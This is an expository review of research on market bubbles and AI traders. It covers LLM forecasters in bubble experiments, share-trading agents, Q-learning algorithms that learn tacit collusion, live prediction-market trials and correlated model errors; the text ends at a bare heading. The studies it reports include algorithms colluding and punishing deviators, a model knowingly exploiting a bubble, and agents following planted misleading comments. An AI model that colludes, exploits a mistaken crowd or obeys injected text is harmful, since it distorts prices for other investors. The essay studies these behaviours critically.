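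In *Cognitive Bubbles*, Bosch-Rosa, Meissner and Bosch-Domènech (2018) tested whether laboratory markets bubble and crash because some participants are confused. They gave participants reasoning tests, then ran separate markets for high and low scorers. The low scorers produced the usual bubbles and crashes, while the high scorers traded close to fundamental value.

This is the comparison set out at the start in which capable traders replace ordinary ones, and they correct the price almost fully. It supports the view that ability stabilizes markets, but only when every trader has it. A high scorer surrounded by other high scorers has nobody to sell an overpriced asset to, so there is no bubble to ride. Among low scorers, she might sell at once, or she might buy and sell to them later. Bosch-Rosa and his co-authors conclude instead that if confusion causes these bubbles, the experiments may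 not reveal much about real ones. The carve-outs suggest that they have a point, since the institutions that bought those shares presumably understood the arithmetic.

The high scorers had shown that they could reason well. In *In the Mind of the Market*, De Martino, O'Doherty and colleagues (2013) studied the other skill, reading what other people intend. They scanned people's brains while they traded in experimental markets, some of which contained bubbles. During bubbles, activity in a region used to infer others' intentions affected activity in a region used to judge value. The stronger this influence, the more inclined people were to buy at prices above fundamental value. Changes in the flow of other traders' orders seemed to trigger the influence, as if participants were asking themselves what those traders knew.

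De Martino and colleagues call this a case in which a normally useful social skill does harm. These participants seem to have let the crowd change their estimate of what the asset was worth, whereas a deliberate rider like Hoare's Bank keeps its own estimate separate from the crowd's. Both buy, so the difference has little effect on the price as it rises, but someone who has come to believe in the price has no reason to sell before it falls. The participants traded in replays of earlier markets, where their orders could not move the price, so the experiment shows who is likely to join a bubble but not how much larger they would have made it.

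## What AI traders do in experimental and live markets

An experimenter can run the same market fifty times with AI traders, or replace one trader and leave the others alone. Doing this with people is slow and expensive. AI agents also write down their reasons before they act. Most of the agents described here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they worked from much the same instructions that human participants had read.

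### Pay for predicting the price

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, put 15 language models into a market that Hommes and colleagues had run with people in a study published in 2008. Six forecasters play advisers to pension funds. In each of 50 periods they forecast the next period's price, and the funds buy more when the forecasts are higher. The price is

price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05,

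where 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5 percent. The fundamental value is 3/0.05, or 60. An extra dollar on the average forecast adds 1/1.05 dollars to the price, the same 20/21 as in the Amsterdam markets with positive feedback, so the forecasts are strong complements.

The forecasters know the dividend and the interest rate, so they can work out the value. They also see past prices, but not the equation or one another's forecasts. Unlike the Amsterdam participants, they have to forecast two periods beyond the last price they have seen. Anyone who expects a trend to continue therefore extends it by two steps, which makes trends steeper.

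The six forecasters are paid only for how well they predict the price. A perfect forecast earns 1,300 points, and one that is off by 7 or more earns nothing. If all six keep forecasting 100, the price stays at about 98 and each earns 1,204 points a period, even though the price is 38 above the asset's value of 60. A forecaster who alone switched to 60 would be off by more than 30 and earn nothing, so knowing the value helps a forecaster only when the others use it too.

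These forecasters hold no shares, so they can't bet against the price or sell before a crash. For them, riding a bubble just means forecasting what the crowd will do.

### Fifteen models on their own

Saxena and colleagues first filled each market with six copies of one model. They counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods, and tested each agent's forecasts for bias (errors that follow a pattern).

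| Forecasters | Runs with a bubble | Average peak price | Agents with biased forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven mostly small or older models | None | 61 to 95 | 79% to 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 428 | 40% |
| o3 | All | 810 | 22% |
| o3-mini | All | 913 | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | All | 919 | 75% |
| OLMO-Think | All | 954 | 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash | None | 60 to 61 | 0% to 25% |
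| People (2008) | 5 of 6 | 790 | 69% |

In the largest bubbles, the price reached nearly 16 times the asset's value. It would probably have risen further, but the experiment rejected forecasts above 1,000, which kept the price below about 955. The forecasters learned of the limit on forecasts only if they tried to exceed it.

The largest pricing errors in this table came from models of middling ability, which produced enormous bubbles. The strongest models settled on the value, and the weakest kept the price fairly close to 60 even though their forecasts were biased. Saxena and colleagues measured ability by averaging three tests of mathematics, science and coding. They also showed every model the same gently rising prices and asked for the next one, to test how steeply it would extend a trend. The models that formed bubbles could extend curves as well as straight lines, and would forecast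 a steep rise. Fifteen models are too few to establish such a pattern firmly, especially as they came from different companies with different training methods.

A test on a single model is more convincing. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B can work through a problem in writing before it answers, and users can switch this reasoning off. The model formed bubbles in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of the 40 runs with it off, although 90 percent of its agents still made biased forecasts without reasoning. When Saxena and colleagues left reasoning off but told the model to look for curved trends, bubbles formed in 52 percent of runs.

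Here a more capable version of the same agent made the collective error far larger. This counts as amplification if the baseline is the same market with ordinary traders in place of the capable agents. Reasoning made Qwen3-14B better at extending price trends but did not lead it to use the asset's value. The strongest models, like the high-scoring students in *Cognitive Bubbles*, traded at the right price when the other traders were equally able.

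### Six different models in one market

Real markets mix strong and weak traders, so Saxena and colleagues built a market from six models. Two had always formed bubbles (Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think), two were biased but had never formed one (R1-Llama and Gemma), and two had stayed at the asset's value (GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash).

In 50 runs of this market, bubbles formed 52 percent of the time. In 30 percent of runs the price hardly moved, and in the rest it wandered without forming a bubble. Some bubbles appeared only after 25 fairly calm periods. The outcome was still unpredictable when the models were set to give less random answers, with bubbles forming in roughly half of a smaller set of runs.

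The two strongest models must have joined in, because the price went well above 655, which is about as high as it could have gone if both had kept forecasting 60. In a market full of agents like themselves, these models had looked like perfect fundamental investors, but they were forecasting 60 because that was what the price would be.

Saxena and colleagues tried only one mixture of six different models, so the figure of 52 percent describes that mixture and nothing more general.

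### One strong forecaster and five trend-followers

Saxena and colleagues placed one stronger model in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, and bubbles formed in every run. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash both began by forecasting 60, but switched to following the trend after those forecasts earned them very little.

GPT-5 Mini switched gradually, first averaging the value with the trend and then dropping the value. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to infer what the other forecasters were doing, predict their next forecasts and base its own on those.

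| Sixth forecaster | Its earnings per period | Average earnings of the five Qwens | Periods from start to peak | Periods for the price to halve after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |

Gemini-3-Flash earned 38 percent more than the Qwen models alongside it, while GPT-5 Mini earned less than the models alongside it. Both could calculate the value, so the difference came from how well they predicted the other traders. Gemini-3-Flash still earned well under half of the possible 1,300 points, so its predictions were far from perfect.

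Saxena and colleagues conclude that Gemini-3-Flash exploited the weaker agents and made the market more volatile, while GPT-5 Mini calmed it. Bubbles became shorter and sharper with Gemini-3-Flash, but a sharper bubble isn't necessarily a larger pricing error. They report the timing of these markets' bubbles but not their height or the average overpricing.

The peaks can't have risen by much, because six Qwens already took the price to 919 on average and the limit was about 955. If bubbles in all three markets peaked at the same height and prices rose and fell in straight lines, the total overpricing over a bubble's life would be about a quarter smaller with Gemini-3-Flash, the exploiter, than with a sixth Qwen, and about a sixth larger with GPT-5 Mini, the calming influence. But shorter bubbles leave room for more of them in 50 periods, and the timings cover only the first bubble in each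 run. The experiment therefore shows that a strong model profited from a mistaken crowd by joining it, but not whether the crowd's error grew.

Recognizing the truth is easier than acting on it. A sixth forecaster who stuck to 60 would have kept the price below 806, whatever the Qwens did. Gemini-3-Flash gave up this modest restraint on the price because sticking to 60 would have earned it nothing for most of the bubble. A price of 806 is still a huge bubble, and robots that always predicted the fundamental price had also failed to stabilize Hommes's earlier markets.

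### Had the models read about the experiment?

The original experiment was published in 2008, so a model trained on the internet may have seen it in training. Gemini-3-Flash sometimes referred to the price equation, which it had not been shown. Saxena and colleagues searched the agents' written reasons for words suggesting that they recognized the experiment. They also asked each model which experiment the instructions came from, what that experiment found and how high its bubbles rose.

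o3, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-4.1 all identified the study. Gemini-2.5-Flash didn't, but it described the main result correctly. The smaller models showed no sign of recognising anything. None of the models knew that the bubbles had approached 1,000, and most guessed a peak between 100 and 300. Saxena and colleagues infer that memory doesn't explain their main results.

That is mostly persuasive. o3 recognised the experiment and still formed bubbles in every run, and GPT-5 Mini recognised it too but earned far less than Gemini-3-Flash. Recognition alone doesn't lead a model to the value. But all three models that settled at 60 showed some sign of prior exposure to the study, so ability alone may not explain their results. Gemini-3-Flash also had a roughly correct account of how forecasts set the price, which the Qwens apparently lacked, and some of its profit may have come from this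 better information. A human trader who had studied similar markets would have the same advantage.

### Agents that buy and sell shares

Advisers who only forecast are simplified traders. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) gave their agents shares and cash to trade. Each market had 20 copies of one model, and each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares. Each period, cash earned 5 percent interest and a share paid a dividend of either 0.4 or 1.0, averaging 0.7. After 20 periods, the experimenters bought back every share for 14. A share was therefore worth 14 (0.7/0.05) throughout, and the experimenters told the agents this in the instructions.

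The agents submitted their orders at the same time, and a computer set the single price at which the most shares would trade. The agents couldn't borrow money or sell short.

Ouyang and Sui tested 14 models, alone and then in markets split evenly between two models. They report the average squared gap between the price and 14. The square root of that figure gives a typical error in the same units as the price:

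| Model | Typical error in a market of its own | Typical error in mixed markets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.7 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 10.3 | 7.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Under 0.1 | 1.4 |

Newer models aren't reliably steadier traders. Llama 3.3 performed almost perfectly, a large improvement on its predecessor's terrible results, but Claude 3.7 did slightly worse than Claude 3.5.

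In several pairings, a sensible model reduced the error of a bubble-prone one. In others, the price was about as wrong as when the worse model traded alone. Ouyang and Sui suggest that speculative agents can pull rational ones into overpaying, but the ban on short selling could also explain the result. Once the sensible agents have sold their shares, they can't push the price down further. The remaining owners can then keep trading among themselves at 20 or 25, so the price could be wrong even if no capable agent had joined in the overpaying.

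The agents' notes are more suggestive. Ouyang and Sui had another model, DeepSeek, score them from 0 to 1 for twenty kinds of reasoning. When the price was above 14, the score for knowingly buying an overpriced share to resell it was 0.21 higher than at other times, and the score for chasing trends was 0.18 higher. Agents also wrote slightly more about the difficulty of knowing when others would sell, the central problem in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model.

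Part of this increase was inevitable, because an agent can't write about riding a bubble when there isn't one. But the notes were still somewhat related to behaviour. Agents whose plans leaned towards buying were about 20 percentage points more likely to be net buyers in the next period than the score for a neutral plan would imply. The agents also expected recent price rises to continue, even though they knew the share's value was fixed at 14. Riders and believers are therefore hard to separate among these agents, as they were among the people whose brains were scanned.

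### Why two similar experiments disagree

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, had already run nearly the same market with six older models and reached a more reassuring conclusion. They also ran 19 markets with people, in which the average price was typically about 21 away from the asset's value of 14. The gap was 0.9 in markets of GPT-4o and 0.7 in markets of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash, but both were small by human standards, and Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below the asset's value.

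Henning and colleagues then put four copies of each model into one market and ran it three times. The price stayed near 14 in two runs and formed a bubble in the third. The models that had priced the share best on their own did not finish richest. Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro came first and second, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, although only about 3 percent separated the top model from the bottom one.

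In Ouyang and Sui's version, GPT-4o missed by 5.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 4.3, roughly six times as much as in the earlier experiment. The rules were almost identical, though Henning and colleagues ran 30 periods instead of 20, and details of the instructions probably differed. If the same models can look rational in one version and speculative in the next, a single experiment is weak evidence of how a model would trade in a real market.

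According to Saxena and colleagues, *Large Language Models as Simulated Human Investors* (Wang et al., 2025) found that recent reasoning models traded on fundamental value. Ouyang and Sui report that *AI Bubbles with Large Language Models* (Cartea et al., 2026) used games in which players decide one after another whether to join a bubble, and found that more reasoning effort made the models less willing to speculate but didn't stop them. In Qwen3-14B, by contrast, reasoning had created the bubbles. Both results would make sense if a little more thought helps a weak model see the trend and a lot more helps a strong one see where it ends, but nobody has tested this directly.

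### Changing the instructions

Ouyang and Sui also rewrote the agents' instructions. Some versions encouraged a particular habit of thought and others discouraged it, and every agent in a market received the same one. Their table of results appears to give average prices, although the text describes the numbers as scores for the agents' reasoning. Read as prices, they compare with a value of 14 as follows:

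| Habit of thought | Average price when encouraged | Average price when discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 16.96 | 16.96 |
| Believing that old rules of valuation no longer apply | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Buying to resell at a higher price | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Extending past trends instead of relying on value | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Worrying about when others will sell | 16.79 | 16.94 |
| Fearing losses | 14.09 | 16.80 |

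Overpricing ranged from almost nothing to more than 8, depending on a few sentences in the agents' instructions. The agents knew the value in every version, so the instructions changed how they used that knowledge. Telling them to fear losses reduced overpricing about as much as any other instruction, even though economists usually consider an exaggerated fear of losses a bias.

Ouyang and Sui propose that regulators could require stabilizing instructions in commercial trading systems, but their evidence comes from markets in which every agent obeys the instructions. A firm whose agent alone refused to ride a bubble would lose profits to the others, much as a fixed forecast of 60 earned nothing in a market with five Qwen agents. Ouyang and Sui also note that many commercial trading systems learn by trial and error and may not read instructions at all.

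### Algorithms that learn to hold back

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which two or more trading algorithms know exactly what an asset is worth. The algorithms trade against noise traders and against investors who ignore news, while a market maker sets the price. A new asset arrives every period.

Each algorithm keeps a score for every trade it could make in every situation it might face. After each trade, it updates one score:

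new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit just made + ρ × best score in the new situation).

α is the weight the algorithm gives to its latest experience, and ρ is the weight it gives to future profits. The algorithm usually makes the trade with the highest score, but occasionally tries one at random. This method, called Q-learning, involves no language and no theory about other traders.

Informed traders can earn more if they all buy less, as a made-up example shows. An asset is worth 110 dollars, other investors expect 100, and every share the informed traders buy raises the price by a dollar. Two traders who compete will push the price to about 106.70 and earn 22 dollars between them. If they act as a single monopolist, they stop at 105 and earn 25. Ten competing traders would push the price to about 109 and earn only 8 dollars in total, so they would gain much more by holding back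 but would find it harder to sustain.

The algorithms of Dou and colleagues learned in two ways to trade cautiously without communicating. One arises when there is little noise trading, so that last period's price shows whether any algorithm traded heavily. The algorithms learn to trade cautiously after a moderate price movement and heavily after a large one. If one algorithm trades heavily while the others are cautious, it therefore sets off a period of fierce competition, which makes the deviation unprofitable. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

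When there is a lot of noise, the algorithms become cautious because of a flaw in how they learn. Suppose an algorithm buys heavily just as noise traders happen to buy too. The price jumps, the algorithm loses money, and its score for heavy buying falls so far that it rarely tries that again. If noise traders happen to sell instead, the algorithm makes a large profit and gives heavy buying too high a score, but it then repeats the trade until experience brings the score back down. As a result, only the overly low scores persist. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and it is nearly as profitable, because all the algorithms become cautious together.

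By either route, stronger collusion left prices less informative and further from value than competition would have. The algorithms still corrected the price, but only weakly. In the example, a price of 105 is closer to 110 than a price of 100 is, so even cautious trading by the algorithms leaves the market better off than it would be without them. A more capable learner would presumably lose the flaw but keep the punishment strategy, so greater ability might not remove the problem.

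In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), the financial writer Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements. Dou and colleagues partly concede the point, acknowledging that other researchers would not count the learning flaw as collusion. The label matters legally, because courts look for communication or shared intent in competition cases, but it doesn't affect the price. A better reason for caution is that these results come from simulations with fairly simple algorithms, so they don't establish that real trading firms' systems behave the same way.

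### Trading with real money

Some researchers have let language models trade in live prediction markets. A contract in these markets pays a dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 20 cents implies a 20 percent chance. These markets ought to suit an agent that knows the truth, because many contracts pay out within days or weeks, and a trader who holds one until then doesn't need to predict what other traders will think.

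In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on the exchange Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes, with at most 15 percent of their money in any one market. All six lost between 16 and 31 percent of their money. Models that did more research didn't perform better.

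From 9 February the same models also traded on another exchange, Polymarket, and lost only 1.1 percent on average. They traded there for half as long and could search the whole exchange for contracts instead of choosing from a fixed list, so the two results aren't directly comparable. One newer model gained 6 percent in three days of simulated trading, which is too short to tell skill from luck.

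Losses like these don't necessarily mean the models forecast badly. Traders pay fees and buy at slightly higher prices than they can sell at, so frequent trading is expensive even for those with accurate beliefs. Arora and Malpani (2026), in *PredictionMarketBench*, replayed past Kalshi markets with these costs included and found that careless trading can lose money through fees as well as wrong bets. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), which describes an agent trading on Polymarket with real money, also treats making a forecast and turning it into a good trade as separate problems.

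There is little evidence from live markets on whether AI traders correct or amplify collective errors. Zhang and colleagues kept their agents' positions too small to affect prices. The models also lost money, so they resemble Friedman's amateurs more than the professionals who profit at the amateurs' expense. AI may already have more influence through advice than through its own trades. Saxena and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Lloyds Banking Group in which 56 percent of British adults had used AI in the past year to help manage their money. A model that advises thousands of savers is much like the pension fund advisers in the experiment, because the savers' purchases help make its forecasts come true.

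### How old these models are

Most of these results come from models that were about a year old or older by December 2026. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash date from 2025 and were the smaller, cheaper versions of their makers' models at the time. Most of the models in the two share-trading experiments are older than that. Zhang and colleagues also tested four newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only for three days in March 2026 and with simulated money.

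Newer models would probably find the value of 60 or 14 more reliably, and they might lose less money on Kalshi. They would presumably also be better at predicting the other forecasters, which was the profitable skill in a market with five trend-followers. But newer models are more likely to have been trained on accounts of these experiments, so researchers will need markets with unfamiliar rules to tell skill from memory.

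## Why better AI models tend to make the same mistakes

The AI traders in these experiments often knew what an asset was worth but followed the crowd anyway. AI agents can also go wrong together because they all believe the same false thing. Averaging their answers can't remove an error they all share. Researchers call this problem *monoculture*, meaning that many decisions depend on models so alike that they fail together. Using models from several companies would solve it if those models made different mistakes.

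### How better forecasters can make a worse crowd

Suppose that N forecasters are each unbiased, which means that over many questions their overestimates balance their underestimates. Let v be the average squared error of one forecaster. Let ρ be the *error correlation*, or how far two forecasters' mistakes fall on the same questions and in the same direction. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. If v is the same for every forecaster and ρ for every pair, the expected squared error of their average forecast is

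v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

This comes from squaring the sum of the N errors. The result contains N terms that multiply a forecaster's error by itself, which average v, and N(N − 1) terms that multiply two different forecasters' errors, which average ρv. Dividing the total by N² gives the formula. Adding forecasters shrinks the formula's second part towards zero, but ρv remains however many there are.

Now replace the forecasters with better ones, whose squared error is 40 percent smaller but who share more of their mistakes:

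| Number of forecasters | Squared error of the average, ordinary forecasters (v = 1, ρ = 0.3) | Squared error of the average, better forecasters (v = 0.6, ρ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.42 |

With these numbers, the better forecasters have a smaller collective error than the ordinary ones in groups of up to four, and a larger one in bigger groups. Replacing ten ordinary forecasters with ten better ones would therefore increase the collective error, even though all ten report what they believe.

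The *effective number of independent forecasters* is

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

A group's effective size is the number of equally accurate forecasters with unrelated errors who would do as well as the group. The ten ordinary forecasters are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and the ten better ones to 1.4. Effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between forecasters' errors, so with ρ at 0.7 even a million forecasters are equivalent to only 1.4. It measures how much the group improves on its members' individual accuracy, not how accurate the group is.

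Better forecasters make a large group less accurate only if the correlation between their errors rises proportionally more than their individual errors shrink. The group's error is close to ρv, so in this example the improvement reduces it as long as ρ stays below 0.5.

### Accurate models pick the same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the published answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice tests. Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the study looked only at questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

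Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. On the smaller leaderboard, a shared company raised agreement by 2 percentage points, while agreement rose by more than 13 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the larger leaderboard, a shared company raised agreement by 7 points and higher accuracy raised it by 5. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and again the more accurate models made more similar errors.

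Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a different measure. They measured how much more two models agreed than they would by chance given their accuracy, as a fraction of the largest excess possible. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the group, the more its members' mistakes overlapped. This held in all 14 subjects of one test and in most tasks of another.

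The models in both studies are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two answers was better, a task developers often give models when training other models. On 400 pairs of answers, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92 percent of the time on average. Their error correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Five small open models were right only 66 percent of the time, but their error correlation was 0.20, so they were equivalent to 2.8 independent judges.

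Using models from several companies gave little protection against shared mistakes. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading judges from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models.

### Ten forecasters worth one and a half

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, bet against an automated market maker. Each question had one true and one false answer. The agents started with 100 dollars each and kept their winnings over 50 questions, so accurate agents could place larger bets later. This is Friedman's selection mechanism, but there is very little to select among when all the agents are copies of one model.

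The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for a single copy. That difference is within the margin of error, so the market probably did no harm, but it didn't help either. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies all scored between 66 and 70 percent. The error correlation between four small models from different companies was lower, at 0.40, which would make ten forecasters worth about 2.2 independent ones. The questions came from a test built around popular misconceptions, which may have made the models look more alike than they usually are.

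In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions about real events from the forecasting website Metaculus. The error correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, while Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. By the formula, all three models together were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Leaving out the 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

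These figures overstate how many avoidable mistakes the models share. Imagine two perfect forecasters who both correctly give every event a 70 percent chance. Whenever an event fails to happen, both are off by 0.7, and their error correlation is 1 even though neither has made a mistake. Some of the models' correlation is shared bad luck of this kind. It can't all be luck, though, because the website's human forecasters did much better on the same questions, with an average squared error of 0.08 compared with 0.16 to 0.18 for the models. (The models saw only the question and some background, which may account for part of the gap.)

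Later models seem to have the same problem. According to *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), the strongest general-purpose models made tightly correlated predictions on questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament, although predictions from Grok 4 and a model trained specifically for forecasting were somewhat less correlated with the others.

Spiro also looked for signs that people had adopted the models' errors. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the human forecasts later moved towards the models' answers. But they also moved towards the truth, and once Spiro adjusted for that, no clear influence remained. This is weak evidence that people are resisting the models, because the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled and less likely than most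 people to copy a chatbot.

Before ChatGPT launched, people overestimated the chances of much the same kinds of events as the models later did. The correlation between human and model biases across five subject areas was 0.87. After the launch, the resemblance disappeared. With only five subject areas, either result could be due to chance. If the early resemblance is real, the models probably learned these biases from what people had written. They would then be bad at correcting a human crowd, because they would share its biases on the questions where it most needed correcting.

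### Shared data, similar training and hard questions

Companies train their models on much the same internet text, so a mistake that is common online can end up in all of them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers 15 small models' rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less affected by extreme values. Errors were no more alike among models from the same family than among the rest, which fits a cause common to the whole industry.

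Developers usually finish a model by training it towards answers that people or other models prefer, which may also make copies of the model more likely to share mistakes. Begin and colleagues compared small and large versions of an open model, Tulu 3, before and after this step. The error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the large one. The large version's accuracy also rose, from 68 to 78 percent.

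This shows that a model becomes more consistent with itself, but that could happen without it becoming more like its competitors. When Hossain and colleagues gave three different models 100 steps of preference training, far less than a commercial model receives, the correlation between the judges built on them fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. However, Goel and colleagues found that similarity between different developers' models rose more steeply with accuracy among models trained to follow instructions. They suggest that developers may have used similar instruction data.

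Correlation can also rise with ability simply because better models make fewer random mistakes, so shared mistakes make up more of their errors. Take a made-up test of 100 questions, ten of which have a wrong answer so tempting that every model chooses it. On the other 90, mistakes are random, and a weak model gets 30 wrong while a strong model gets 3 wrong. The shared mistakes then account for 10 of the weak model's 40 errors and 10 of the strong model's 13.

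| | Weak models | Strong models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that one model gets wrong | 40 | 13 |
| Questions that two models both get wrong | 20 | 10 |
| Error correlation | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| Questions that a very large majority vote gets wrong | 10 | 10 |

Stronger models make few random mistakes, so most of the mistakes they still make are shared. They have not developed a new common weakness, and the group as a whole does not perform worse as a result.

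Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that differences in question difficulty could account for much of the published evidence. When they reanalysed the leaderboard data with a statistical model that allowed for these differences, most of the excess correlations between models shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) makes a related criticism of research on open-ended writing. It finds that models' answers do converge, but less than a weak comparison had suggested.

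But adjusting for question difficulty can also hide monoculture, because a question that falls in a blind spot shared by every model will be counted as hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models looked almost unrelated. As they added other companies' models, the similarity among OpenAI's became visible. They conclude that they can't tell which explanation is right for that leaderboard.

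Other evidence suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on the hardest questions. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult each item was for the small open models, and the correlation among the leading judges on the first set of answers barely changed. That adjustment would not account for questions that only strong models find confusing.

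Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten tests. For each pair, they used the other 36 models' answers to estimate how often the two would choose the same wrong answer by chance. They also measured how well a program could compress the two models' writing together, since texts with shared patterns compress better. Agreement on wrong answers beyond the chance level was about half as large among pairs whose writing had the least in common as among pairs whose writing had the most in common. Some combinations of models are therefore more independent than others, and knowing which company made each model doesn't help much in identifying them.

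When every model fails a question, the group is equally wrong whatever the cause. The cause still affects the remedy, because adding a different model helps only if it fails on different questions.

### When errors become rare

One could object that correlated errors hardly matter if there are few of them, and Hossain and colleagues' results partly support this. On their first set of answers, a majority vote of the three leading judges was right 93.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent for a mixed panel of 11 and 70.5 percent for the five small judges, whose errors were more independent.

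In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues also found that firms hired the best candidates when each used the latest model from a different company, even though those models were more correlated than a random selection. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a contest to predict how well new ventures would do, in which a combination of 20 models did worse than the best model alone. Diversity is therefore a poor reason to replace an accurate model with a less accurate one.

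The reply is weaker where models are still often wrong. On a second set of 300 pairs of answers, about safety, the three leading judges were right 71 percent of the time individually but only 68 percent by majority vote. The mixed panel's members were right 67 percent of the time individually and 71 percent by majority vote. With so few pairs, these differences could be chance, but they are what the formula predicts.

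Correlated errors also make agreement a bad check on accuracy. If three judges each err 8 percent of the time independently, their majority vote will be wrong less than 2 percent of the time. The three leading judges' vote was wrong 6.7 percent of the time, so consulting two more judges reduced errors only slightly. A user who took their agreement as near-proof would be much too confident.

### Traders who react alike

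Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured correlation among AI traders. They gave seven models the same 64 trading situations, which varied in the gap between price and value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They estimated how strongly each model's orders responded to the gap. They called this response corrective, because it moves the price towards value, and the rest of each order non-corrective. They then compared the non-corrective parts across all 21 pairs of models.

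The more capable two models were, the more strongly their non-corrective orders were correlated. This held whether Ross and colleagues measured capability by a general test of knowledge and reasoning or by people's votes between chatbots. They calculated that averaging any number of such models would remove only about half the variance of one model's non-corrective trading. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to the correlation between their orders.

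This evidence is suggestive but thin. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they supply much less information than 21 independent pairs would. The study lists two models from each of four companies, so at most three of the pairs can have shared a maker. Three pairs are too few to rule out an effect that Kim and colleagues found with thousands. The non-corrective orders also aren't all mistakes. Every model saw the same trends and analysts' opinions, and capable models may have responded to them in the same sensible way while weaker ones responded erratically.

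Ross and colleagues ran markets that combined copies of one model with traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and the agents received a somewhat noisy estimate of it. As the model's share of the traders rose, the price followed the value more closely. When all the traders were AI agents, the average gap between price and value was 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, corrected the price least because it traded most cautiously.

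In another version, every agent read eight comments each round claiming that the estimate of value was 25 to 30 percent too high. The price then became less accurate as AI traders replaced random ones. In markets with only AI traders, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as in markets with only random traders. Sonnet moved the price towards value with 42 percent of its orders, compared with 54 percent for Haiku and 68 percent for Gemini. All three had done so with every order when the comments were a harmless mixture.

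This is amplification relative to random traders. But the comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly tested obedience. The study also doesn't establish the claim in its title, because correlation rose with capability in one experiment, while the damage from a shared falsehood appeared in the other. That second experiment used only three models, which is too few to show that the damage grows with capability.

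### Nobody left to take the other side

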